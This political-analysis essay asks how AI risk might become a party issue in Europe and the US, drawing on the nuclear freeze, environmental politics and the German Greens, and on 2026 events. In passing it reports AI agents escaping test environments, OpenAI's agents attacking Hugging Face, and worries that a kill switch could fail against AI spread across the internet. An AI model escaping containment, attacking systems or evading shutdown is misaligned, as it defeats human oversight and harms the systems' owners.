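Members talked much more directly about AI risk that autumn. Ursula von der Leyen, the center-right president of the Commission, echoed Amodei's warning in her annual speech to the Parliament. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which several members compared the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons.

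Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" with binding rules for the United States and China, citing reports of AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Referring to Amodei's essay, his colleague Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post". The strictest inspection plan in Soares's account came from Axel Voss, a center-right German Christian Democrat. He wanted an international inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before AI systems reach the market.

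Voss sits in the same group as Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped negotiate the Omnibus. She said that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. The two positions can be reconciled, since a treaty on frontier models would mostly restrain American and Chinese companies and a lighter AI Act would help European ones. Still, a voter would struggle to tell from these speeches what the center-right intends to do about AI risk.

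Much of the debate was about compensation. In 2025 the Commission had withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Jozef Síkela, who spoke for the Commission, blamed the reluctance of national governments. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes, and she wanted the same for AI companies. Liability might make developers more careful, but it works best for damage a company can afford to pay for. After a catastrophe, there might be no company left to sue, or too little money to compensate everyone.

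In November the Parliament passed a resolution calling for an international agreement modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The agreement would cover "technologies with global security and societal implications", and most of the resolution concerns elections, public administration and the use of AI by EU institutions. The resolution does not bind the Commission or any government. It shows that a majority was willing to accept the comparison with nuclear weapons, but members gave up nothing by voting for it.

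### A law without an owner

Among the established parties, the Greens come closest to adopting AI risk, judging by what their MEPs said in October. They also have experience campaigning on dangers that experts noticed first. But voters know them for climate and the environment, and 35 of the 46 Greens who took part in the Omnibus vote supported it. Volt and the Pirates also have little reason to change their focus, since Volt exists to unite Europe and the Pirates exist to defend digital rights.

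The AI Act gave no party ownership of the issue, partly because so many parties helped make it. The Commission proposed it, a Socialist and a liberal led the Parliament's negotiations, and national governments of every kind approved it. Egan argues that a party owns an issue because its priorities differ from its rivals'. But most EU laws need votes from several political groups, so a party has few chances to be seen acting alone. Voters also choose between national parties in European elections, and many could not name the group their party belongs to.

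Voters' priorities give parties another reason to talk about issues besides AI risk. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey, conducted before the warnings of 2026, of 24,493 people in 11 countries, seven of them in the EU. In every country a majority wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain.

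The survey also described different effects of AI at work, and respondents wanted the strictest rules when AI destroyed jobs without raising profits. They wanted much looser rules when it created jobs as well. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, as strongly among supporters of the radical right as among anyone else.

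The scenarios concerned employment, so the results do not show whether people care more about jobs than about catastrophe. They do suggest how a party could win votes on AI, and a radical right party could do it as easily as a left-wing one. Sacchi and Buzzelli see an opening for the left because the populist right has begun to fall out with large technology companies. A party that took this opening would probably become known for protecting workers from AI, which it could do without any policy on frontier models.

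European parties can also promise less on AI risk than on jobs. A Dutch or Swedish government, like the British one, cannot stop a dangerous training run in the United States or China. It can ask the EU to enforce the AI Act on models sold in Europe and press for a treaty, as RegleraAI.nu and Lagodinsky both want. A candidate who campaigned on that would have to explain why the American and Chinese governments would listen, while one who promised to protect jobs could point to laws their own parliament can pass.

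## How nuclear and environmental risks became party issues

American Democrats called for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s and lost the 1984 presidential election badly. They also became known for protecting the environment, which both parties had originally supported. In Germany, the Greens grew out of the movement against nuclear power, and Angela Merkel's conservatives adopted their position in 2011. These cases suggest that public concern does little to commit a party to a position unless organized groups or rival parties can punish it for backing down.

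### The nuclear freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, urged peace groups to demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that several groups already wanted the United States to stop on its own. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree to a freeze if it covered both countries.

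Ronald Reagan unintentionally helped the freeze campaign grow. After he became president in 1981, he began a large nuclear build-up, and officials in his administration talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In the fall of 1982, freeze measures were on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together had about a third of the electorate. They passed in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. New Jersey's measure won 66 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, and the measure in California, Reagan's home state, won 52 percent. National polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent for a freeze.

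Voters gave up nothing by supporting a nuclear freeze. California's ballot measure only required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials (UC Law SF, 1982). By contrast, many of the data center measures of 2026 had legal force.

Congress was slower to act. In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favor (The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*). The full House passed one only on 4 May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Both sides claimed victory after more than 40 hours of debate (Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*).

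Both had a case, because the resolution had many exceptions. The United States could keep modernizing its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement (summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). Reagan's supporters also added an amendment, by 221 votes to 203, that would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). The resolution was not binding, and the Senate set a similar proposal aside that October by 58 votes to 40 (Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317*).

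Votes on weapons funding tested politicians' commitment more than the freeze resolution did. In December 1982 the House voted to cut off $988 million for building the MX, a missile with ten warheads, and The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* linked the vote to that fall's elections. But soon after the House passed the freeze resolution, Congress approved money for the MX. Maar argues in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections and then weakened it in legislation.

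Democrats supplied most of the votes for the nuclear freeze but did not fully adopt it as a party issue. On one procedural vote, all 214 members who sided with the resolution's sponsors were Democrats, but 34 other Democrats voted with the Republicans. Tip O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker, insisted that the freeze was not a Democratic issue.

The Democratic Party's platform (1984) was much clearer. It promised that on his first day in office, a Democratic president would propose a temporary halt to some weapons tests, which would lead to talks on a "comprehensive, mutual and verifiable freeze". He would also end production of the MX missile. The platform named a danger and a remedy, as a serious pledge on AI risk would. But it was nearly 44,000 words long, and the freeze was one of many proposals in it.

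### Did support for the freeze turn into votes?

Reagan won the 1984 election by 525 electoral votes to 13. In an ABC News exit poll, 16 percent of voters said they were thinking about the nuclear freeze, and two-thirds of that group voted for his Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale (The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win*).

Mondale won about 41 percent of the vote nationally, so he must have won about 36 percent among everyone else. If the freeze explained the whole difference between the two groups, it added about 5 points to his share, and he still lost to Reagan by more than 17 points. The freeze's effect was probably smaller, because many people who cared about it would have voted for a Democrat anyway.

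Most supporters of the freeze did not vote on it. If 72 percent of voters still wanted a freeze in 1984, then more than 40 percent of those supporters must have voted against Mondale, even if all his voters shared his support for it. Support may have fallen by then, since the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. But voters also had other priorities. In ANES's *Overview of the 1984 National Election Studies*, 36 percent of people named government spending among the country's most important problems, 29 percent named unemployment, 16 percent disarmament, and 12 percent nuclear war.

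Nuclear weapons were an awkward subject for Democrats because they also reminded voters of national defense, where Republicans had the better reputation. In the ABC poll, 18 percent of Reagan's supporters said his enthusiasm for military strength was crucial to their vote. But defense also hurt him with some voters. Time's *Election '84* found that one in five voters called military spending the main factor, and that 61 percent of those voters backed Mondale.

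Reagan also began to sound more sympathetic to the movement's goal. In April 1982 he started saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he told protesters, "I'm with you." In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. Voters who feared nuclear war could now believe that Reagan had his own plan to prevent it. Mondale supported a freeze but, in Maar's view, did not make arms control a defining issue of the election.

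Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, later agreed with the Soviet Union to make large cuts in nuclear weapons. Wittner gives the movement much of the credit, while other historians emphasize Reagan's own dislike of the weapons. If Wittner is right, the movement got more from a president it opposed than from the party that had adopted its demand.

Organized groups and Reagan's own rhetoric had pushed the Democrats to adopt the freeze. Almost every large religious body in the country supported it, as did the AFL-CIO, the main labor federation. Unions had their own reason to support it. AFSCME, a union of public employees, complained in its 1984 resolution *Nuclear Weapons Freeze* that cuts to domestic programs were paying for the arms build-up. But although the coalition was broad, many of its members were only weakly committed, and the movement shrank as news coverage fell after 1983.

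The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles the nuclear freeze in several ways. It proposes a simple halt to a frightening race, polls suggest wide sympathy for its aim, and a Republican president opposes it. Republicans can shift the debate to competition with China, as they once shifted it to Soviet power. Trump's voluntary accord with the AI companies may also reassure some worried voters, as Reagan's missile shield did. But Sanders and Casar would start the pause in the United States before other countries agreed, a unilateral approach that Forsberg persuaded her allies to avoid. Their bill also has far less support from churches and unions than the freeze campaign had.

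### The environment becomes a Democratic issue

In 1969 an oil spill blackened beaches near Santa Barbara, California, and a polluted river caught fire in Cleveland. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. That year the Clean Air Act passed the House by 375 votes to 1 and the Senate by 73 to 0. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it and created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He had little personal interest in the environment but did not want to leave the issue to Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator who might run against him in 1972.

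With majorities like these, neither party could claim the environment as its own. The parties moved apart as the laws began to cost particular industries money. In the late 1970s, ranchers, miners and loggers in the western states rebelled against federal control of land. Reagan took their side, and his first heads of the Interior Department and the EPA tried to loosen the rules. The 1984 Democratic platform said that protecting nature was "not a partisan issue", but it also attacked Reagan's record on it.

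The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group founded in 1970, has tracked the division. Each year it selects votes in Congress and scores each member from 0 to 100 on how often they took the side it favored. In the early 1970s the average Democrat scored roughly 20 to 25 points higher than the average Republican. By the 2010s the gap was more than 80 points. LCV's *Role of States in Nuclear Waste Siting Decisions* lists 2025 averages of 0 percent for Alabama and 3 percent for Arkansas, where both senators are Republicans, and 97 percent for California, where both are Democrats. The scores exaggerate the division somewhat, because LCV has little reason to select votes on which everybody agrees.

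Environmental activists learned early how to punish politicians at elections. In 1970 the group Environmental Action named a "Dirty Dozen" of members of Congress with poor environmental records, and seven of the 12 lost their races. At first such groups worked with both parties, but they had fewer Republican allies as that party turned against regulation. In 1984 the Sierra Club made its first presidential endorsement, backing the Democrat, Walter Mondale.

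Donors also divided by party. Oil and gas interests gave Republicans roughly 60 percent of their contributions in the 1990 elections and close to 90 percent by 2012. The investor Tom Steyer spent more than $70 million in 2014, mostly to help Democrats who wanted action on climate change. A Republican could now lose donors by supporting strict limits on pollution, while Democrats who opposed them risked a primary challenge.

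The change took decades, and some politicians resisted it. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed a strong new clean air law in 1990, while John Dingell, a powerful Democrat from Michigan, protected the car industry for much of his career. In 2009 the House passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. Democrats had been the party of environmental protection for years, but 44 of them voted against the bill, many from districts that depended on coal, farming or manufacturing, where it would have raised costs. The Senate never voted on it.

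Few people voted on the environment while Democrats were building this reputation. In a 1992 exit poll, 5 percent of voters named it among the one or two issues that mattered most, compared with 42 percent for the economy and jobs (KFF, *Health Care Reform and the 1992 Presidential Election*, 1992). Guber notes in *Voting Preferences and the Environment in the American Electorate* (2001) that commentators expected the environment to become a powerful wedge issue for Democrats after Republicans took Congress in 1994. Earlier research had found little sign that people voted on it.

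Low salience does not rule out issue ownership, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a party to adopt AI risk. The Democrats kept the environment as a party issue because organized groups inside their coalition cared about it even when it was out of the news. Bawn and her co-authors call such groups policy demanders. Groups concerned about AI risk have money but don't seem to have anything like the environmental movement's millions of members. Their largest campaign network supports candidates in both parties, as environmental groups did in the 1970s. If Republicans keep opposing regulation, the network may drift toward the Democrats, as those groups did.

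### Nuclear power and the German Greens

In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, a village in southwestern Germany. Many local winegrowers first objected because they thought steam from the cooling towers would harm their vines. Students and scientists joined them, the protest turned into a wider argument about radiation and accidents, and the station was never built.

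All the parties in the West German parliament supported nuclear power in 1980, so its opponents had nobody to vote for. That year, activists from the anti-nuclear and other movements founded the Greens. The party entered parliament in 1983 with 5.6 percent of the vote, just above the 5 percent threshold. In April 1986, the Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive dust over parts of southern Germany. At their congress later that year, the Social Democrats, who had built many of the country's reactors while in government, voted to phase out nuclear power within ten years.

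The Social Democrats were also losing votes to the Greens and would need them to govern. The first coalition between the two parties, in the state of Hesse, collapsed in 1987 over a plant that processed plutonium. The Greens had shown that they would give up their place in government over nuclear policy. In 1998 the two parties formed a national government, which negotiated with the electricity companies and passed a law in 2002 to close the reactors gradually.

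Merkel's Christian Democrats opposed the phase-out, and in late 2010 her government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the oldest reactors soon shut down. She said that such an accident in a country as advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk.

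Merkel also faced an election on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl. Her Christian Democrats had led the state's government since 1953, and their leader there, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent supporter of nuclear power. They still came first with 39 percent of the vote, but the Greens doubled their share to 24.2 percent and won a majority together with the Social Democrats. Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state. Fukushima was one reason for the result, but polls had shown a close race before the accident, and many voters were also angry about a plan to rebuild Stuttgart's railway station.

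A few days before the vote, a newspaper published meeting minutes in which Merkel's economy minister reportedly told industry leaders that the coming elections were the reason for the suspension. The industry federation said the minutes were wrong. Merkel's reversal lasted, and on 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

Copying the Greens seems to have worked for Merkel, as Meguid's research would predict. In the 2013 national election, the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party won 41.5 percent of the vote, while the Greens fell to 8.4 percent, partly because of an unpopular tax plan. But opposing nuclear power never became a signature issue for the Christian Democrats, and by 2023 they were objecting to the closure of the last three reactors.

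People who object to the noise of a data center might come to worry about AI risk, just as winegrowers who worried about steam from the planned reactor at Wyhl joined a movement against nuclear accidents. But stopping the reactor removed both the steam and the risk of an accident there, while stopping a data center ends the noise but not AI risk. A party could also satisfy a data center's neighbors with quieter fans and lower electricity bills. No similar compromise was possible at Wyhl, because any reactor would have used nuclear fuel.

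### Speed, ownership and everyday use

The freeze campaign took less than five years to get from Forsberg's speech to the Democratic platform, while opponents of nuclear power in Germany took 27 years to get from Wyhl to a phase-out law. They could wait that long because reactors changed slowly, and a policy written in 1980 still made sense in 1998. Frontier AI changes so fast that a particular limit may be out of date before the party campaigning on it can enforce it. The speed could also help a party, since its candidates would keep having new models and incidents to talk about.

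Frontier AI has few owners, so it resembles German nuclear power more than American pollution. Four companies ran Germany's reactors, and closing them put relatively few people out of work. American pollution came from mines, farms, factories and cars in every state, so limits on it affected voters almost everywhere. A rule for only frontier developers would directly cover a handful of companies, although their investments in data centers spread jobs and tax revenue more widely. But a few rich companies can organize more easily than thousands of small ones. Germany's utilities went to court over the 2011 decision to close the reactors, and the government eventually agreed to pay about €2.4 billion in compensation.

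Most voters use AI themselves, unlike nuclear warheads, and the experience of the German Greens shows how much this can matter. Closing nuclear reactors did not require households to replace anything, because other power stations could supply their electricity. But in 2023 the Greens supported a law to phase out new oil and gas boilers, and the backlash badly damaged the party. A pause on training new frontier models would be more like closing reactors, since people could keep using the AI they already had. Opponents of a pause have an obvious interest in making voters confuse it with a ban that covers existing models, which would be more like the boiler law.

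### A risk that no party took up

A party acted in all three cases, so the cases alone cannot show what makes parties act. The same conditions may have existed for dangers that every party ignored.

No large party in Britain or the United States campaigns on antibiotic resistance, though the danger is serious and long known. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use could produce bacteria it would not kill. Researchers writing in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, and a 2016 review for the British government projected that the toll could reach 10 million a year by 2050. Few victims organize, because they are scattered and often don't know that resistance was the problem. Politicians also have no opponent to attack, because no prominent figure calls the danger a hoax.

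AI risk has better prospects in that respect because it has well-funded advocates, identifiable companies to blame and a president who dismisses it. But antibiotic resistance shows that expert agreement and a large death toll are not enough to make a danger a party issue.

Fukushima offers another check, because politicians everywhere saw the same accident. Britain's coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats ordered a safety review but kept its plans for new reactors, which Labour also supported. In Germany, Merkel faced a rival party that was already winning votes on the issue and a major state election 16 days away, and she could copy a phase-out law that had been in force until months earlier. British ministers had no such rival or earlier policy. The comparison is not clean, because Germans were already more hostile to nuclear power before the accident.

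## What could push a party to campaign on AI risk

Four AI shocks reached American politics in the second half of 2026, though none was a disaster like Fukushima. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive asked for slower AI development, and the head of Nvidia lost and regained his job in a spy scandal. By early December these events had led to many statements and several bills, but neither party had committed to acting on AI risk. The race for the 2028 presidential nominations may do more to change that than another warning would.

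### From a news story to a platform

A danger usually becomes a party commitment in steps, each riskier for politicians than the last. While the danger is in the news, they can express concern at almost no risk. Proposing a bill or plan is riskier because it names a remedy that opponents can attack. Rivals for the presidential nomination then have to endorse the remedy, copy it or explain why they won't. If most of them support it, the nominee probably will too, and the party platform will probably include it.

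Democrats developed their 2008 promise on health care while competing for the presidential nomination. In February 2007, John Edwards published a plan to insure every American. His main rivals, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, published their own plans later that year. Edwards lost, but Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in 2010. However, Democrats had wanted wider coverage for decades, and they have no such history with AI risk.

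AI risk went from a public warning to proposed legislation in about two weeks. Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026, and within 24 hours at least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, had responded by calling for regulation. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence followed on 23 September, and two possible presidential candidates co-sponsored the House version. Most of the other possible candidates have called for regulation without backing a pause.

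Some of the proposals predated the events. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the testing bill that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a year before Coxon resigned. It would have fined developers $1 million a day for releasing advanced models without complying.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) outlines political scientist John Kingdon's model of why proposals can wait so long. The model has three independent "streams": the problems that officials notice, the policies that specialists have ready, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance when all three come together.

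In September 2026, Congress had a problem to address and several policies for addressing it, but political conditions were unfavorable. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that the House had four working days left before the election. Republican leaders planned a vote on a narrow data center bill and gave no sign of wanting more. The Democrats Sam Liccardo, Lori Trahan and George Whitesides wrote to the Speaker asking him to cancel the recess until Congress had acted on AI (TRT Haber, *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*). Many other Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027.

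### Why a resignation mattered more than an attack

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often responded by trying to draw more people into the debate or to contain it.

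The kind of damage matters too. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez tanker spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, and public outrage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects and an already polarized debate.

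The Hugging Face attack resembled Three Mile Island more than Exxon Valdez. It was sudden and did real harm, but it left no visible damage to show on television. Coxon's resignation hardly counts as a focusing event, since he was warning about harm that had not happened. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) limits the term to events in a particular place at a particular time.

Yet Coxon's warning drew in politicians who rarely argue about AI, according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. It also revived interest in the July attack, which Hawley asked OpenAI about in a letter the day after Coxon's post. The public may have found a story about a man who gave up his job and his shares easier to follow than one about over a thousand software agents. His colleagues also made him harder to dismiss. International Business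 Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, though he added that current models posed relatively little risk.

Politicians drew different conclusions from the warning. Ted Lieu cited it to support his kill switch bill, and Sanders cited it to support a pause. Coxon told NBC that Congress should let the leading companies regulate themselves while it worked on longer-term rules, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. He also thought a kill switch could soon be useless against AI systems that had spread across the internet.

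Critics tried to contain the story by questioning how Coxon had publicized it. *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, relays a report that a communications firm with clients in the AI safety movement sent an email on 9 September trying to book an interview for him. That day he told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. He told The Washington Post that no organization had helped him promote the announcement before he posted it, and the firm sent its email the day after he posted. Skeptical voters might take his warning less seriously if they thought it was part of a campaign, though professional help would not make it false.

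### What lasted until December

The table compares the first political response to each event with what remained about three weeks to five months later.

| Event in 2026 | First response | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part | Congress had not passed it |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | At least 22 elected officials called for regulation within 24 hours | The superintelligence ban was in committee, and several possible candidates had AI plans |
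| Amodei's call for a slower pace, 12 September | Musk and Altman agreed within hours | The companies had a voluntary accord with Trump |
| Huang's resignation from Nvidia, 12 November | Members of both parties pressed for limits on chip exports | Huang had faced two hearings, and members wanted export limits in the defense bill |

Public attention to Coxon's post faded quickly. International Business Times reported nearly 76 million views within hours, The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported more than 100 million by 12 September, and RedState reported more than 170 million by 25 September. The post gained roughly 5 million views a day over those last 13 days, a small fraction of its first-day audience. Views are also a loose measure of attention, because they include people who scrolled past.

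Voters' priorities did not clearly change either. Very few respondents still named technology as a priority in Gallup's September results, and Navigator found Republicans becoming more favorable toward AI in early October. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI after the warnings, but there is no earlier poll on the same question to show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

Legislators and campaigners stayed interested longer. In November, House members proposed mandatory testing and founded a safety caucus. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement, to halt frontier AI development. But the Associated Press reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on the main parts of a law, whether to override state rules, or whether to create a new Senate committee.

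The Nvidia affair kept AI in the news after the election but turned attention to China and corruption. At the public hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Huang's actions showed why Congress had to regulate technology companies. Her argument was about whether executives can be trusted, and it would apply equally to a company that made video games.

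### Candidates who need to stand out

Candidates for a party's nomination agree on most issues, so they look for a few on which they can differ. PhillyVoice's *Philly named one of three finalists to host 2028 Democratic National Convention* (2026) lists seven possible Democratic contenders. If they split the vote equally, each would get about 14 percent, just under the 15 percent that Democratic candidates normally need in a state or district to win delegates there. A small group of committed supporters can therefore keep a campaign going.

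An unpopular position can be useful in a primary. In *Special Edition* (2026), Chris Lehane cites his own polling, in which 24 percent of voters favored a pause in AI development. Lehane is OpenAI's head of global affairs, so his employer has a stake in the result. A candidate could not win a general election with only those voters. But if Democratic primary voters supported a pause at the same rate, and half of those supporters chose a candidate for backing one, the candidate would start with 12 percent of the primary vote. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because few voters rank AI above the cost of living.

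Competition can also push candidates toward stricter positions. Pete Buttigieg and Gavin Newsom have both raised the idea of a kill switch, so another candidate would attract little notice by proposing one. To stand out, a candidate could propose a pause or name the tests a model must pass before release. Frontrunners have less reason to risk taking a stricter position.

Republicans have a similar opening. Steve Bannon said in December that the speed of AI development would help determine the favorite for 2028, according to Boursorama. Ron DeSantis appears to be preparing another presidential run, ABC News reports. If Trump backs JD Vance, DeSantis will need issues on which Republican voters might prefer him to Vance, and AI could be one.

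### Job losses, a new majority and Trump

Visible job losses would probably make voters care more about AI than any researcher's warning would, because laid-off workers don't need an expert to explain what went wrong. But the obvious remedies are retraining, unemployment pay and taxes on AI companies, and a party could offer all three without regulating frontier models. Job losses would help a campaign on AI risk mainly by making voters more willing to restrain AI companies in general.

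The new Democratic majority also needs accomplishments to point to after its first two years. It can hold hearings without Trump's signature, and according to Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?*, Greg Casar wants technology executives to testify under oath. Democrats can also pass a bill on frontier models and make Trump veto it. That would show voters a clear difference between the parties, although the bill wouldn't make anyone safer until a later president signed it.

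Democrats could instead look for a bill that Trump would accept. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework. In it, the White House asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate people about AI. A law on those subjects could be useful but would do almost nothing about AI risk. Democrats may therefore have to choose between passing a law and pursuing the dispute that would make them known for AI risk.

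Trump's unpopularity on AI makes the issue more tempting for Democrats. Karthik Ganapathy of Tomorrow Together said of the Republicans, "I'd rather be us than them." But Trump will not be on the ballot in 2028. If the Republican nominee accepts compulsory testing, Democrats who only promised to be stricter than Trump will lose their advantage.

### China, the stock market and everyday use

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a pause than against testing. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* quotes Ted Cruz, who found Coxon's words "scary as hell" but thought a pause was impossible because China would not join it. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots." But Cruz was also working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, so he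 evidently did not think that competition with China ruled out every safety law.

The economy's dependence on AI investment may worry candidates more. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, after the Democratic victory. Business Today put the loss in the trillions of dollars and attributed it to fear of regulation. Share prices can recover, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what regulation would cost. But many Americans hold these shares in their retirement accounts, so a party that campaigned for a pause could expect blame for the next drop in prices, whatever caused it. If the AI boom collapsed before Congress acted, though, AI companies would have less money for politics and less growth to promise.

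Lehane reports that half of Americans use AI at least a few times a week, and that regular users tend to trust it more. People who already trust AI are more likely to use it, so this does not prove that using it reduces fear. In his own polling, 53 percent wanted development to continue with stronger safeguards, 24 percent wanted a pause, and only 13 percent wanted development to continue without stronger safeguards. Candidates who promise testing therefore risk little with these users, though a pause would be harder to sell to them.

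A bipartisan law could remove the conflict that a party needs to campaign on AI risk. In 1990, Congress almost unanimously passed a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, and neither party became known for preventing oil spills. The bill by Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar could have a similar effect if most members of both parties voted for it. The issue might return if models changed so much that the law no longer worked.

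### Democrats make AI risk their own

The Democrats will hold their next convention on 7–10 August 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats narrow their list of 2028 presidential convention sites* (2026). The Republicans will meet in Houston but had not announced dates as of August 2026.

The best argument for Democrats making AI risk their issue is that Trump has taken the opposite side while Democratic voters have become more worried. Rob Flaherty, a co-founder of Tomorrow Together, makes this argument most clearly. He says that "regulating technology is where the voters are", and his group spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation. His argument covers data centers and AI in general, so the party could follow his advice and still say little about catastrophe.

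A sign that a party was making AI risk its own issue would be at least three of its leading candidates endorsing the same binding rule on frontier models by the end of 2027. The rule could be mandatory testing before release, as long as the government could block a model that failed. If the party's August 2028 platform included the rule, the commitment would have lasted beyond the primary.

### Republican populists take it up after Trump

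Republicans were once the more worried party, and Hawley had a bill on loss of control of AI before most Democrats were discussing the issue. According to Reason, the bill would also have asked officials to recommend ways to manage or prevent superintelligence, possibly including nationalization. A Republican who wanted to campaign on AI risk would therefore not need to adopt Sanders's program. Bannon is the best-known advocate of a populist campaign against the AI industry, though he talks about more than AI risk.

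A candidate campaigning on AI risk would find it hard to win Republican votes while Trump was still president and calling the danger a hoax. A good sign would be a Republican winning a state's presidential primary or caucus by the end of March 2028 after campaigning for compulsory tests of frontier models. A victory won by campaigning on electricity bills or children's safety would not count.

### Both parties worry and neither owns it

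People in both parties already worry about AI risk, and Democrats need Republican votes to pass most bills. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman from Florida, asked for a special session of the House in September and called for a "massive bipartisan mobilization of government". Nat Purser, whose organization wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress.

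The clearest sign that neither party had made AI risk its own issue would be a law on frontier models, passed by the end of 2027 with the support of most members of each party in both chambers. Both parties could also worry about AI risk for years without passing anything. In that case, the sign would be a July 2028 poll in which most people answered "neither" or "both equally" when asked which party would do more to prevent an AI catastrophe.

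### AI risk becomes part of a campaign against technology companies

Candidates can attack technology companies without explaining how an AI model might escape human control. Ocasio-Cortez, who calls "tech oligarchs" the greatest threat to humanity, is the most prominent supporter of this approach. Chuck Schumer promised economic populism when Senate Democrats re-elected him as leader, according to Boursorama. He has also listed protecting consumers from data centers' energy costs among his priorities. Lehane says that by early October, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned data centers.

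A campaign against AI companies' wealth and power could still mention AI risk. A candidate could bring up rogue AI in a speech about billionaires, then propose higher taxes and lower electricity bills. A sign that Democrats had taken this approach would be an August 2028 platform that discussed AI under jobs, prices and corporate power but proposed no binding limits or tests for frontier models. Ads before the spring primaries would give an earlier indication, because candidates would already have decided whether to spend their money on ads about loss of control or about the companies' wealth.
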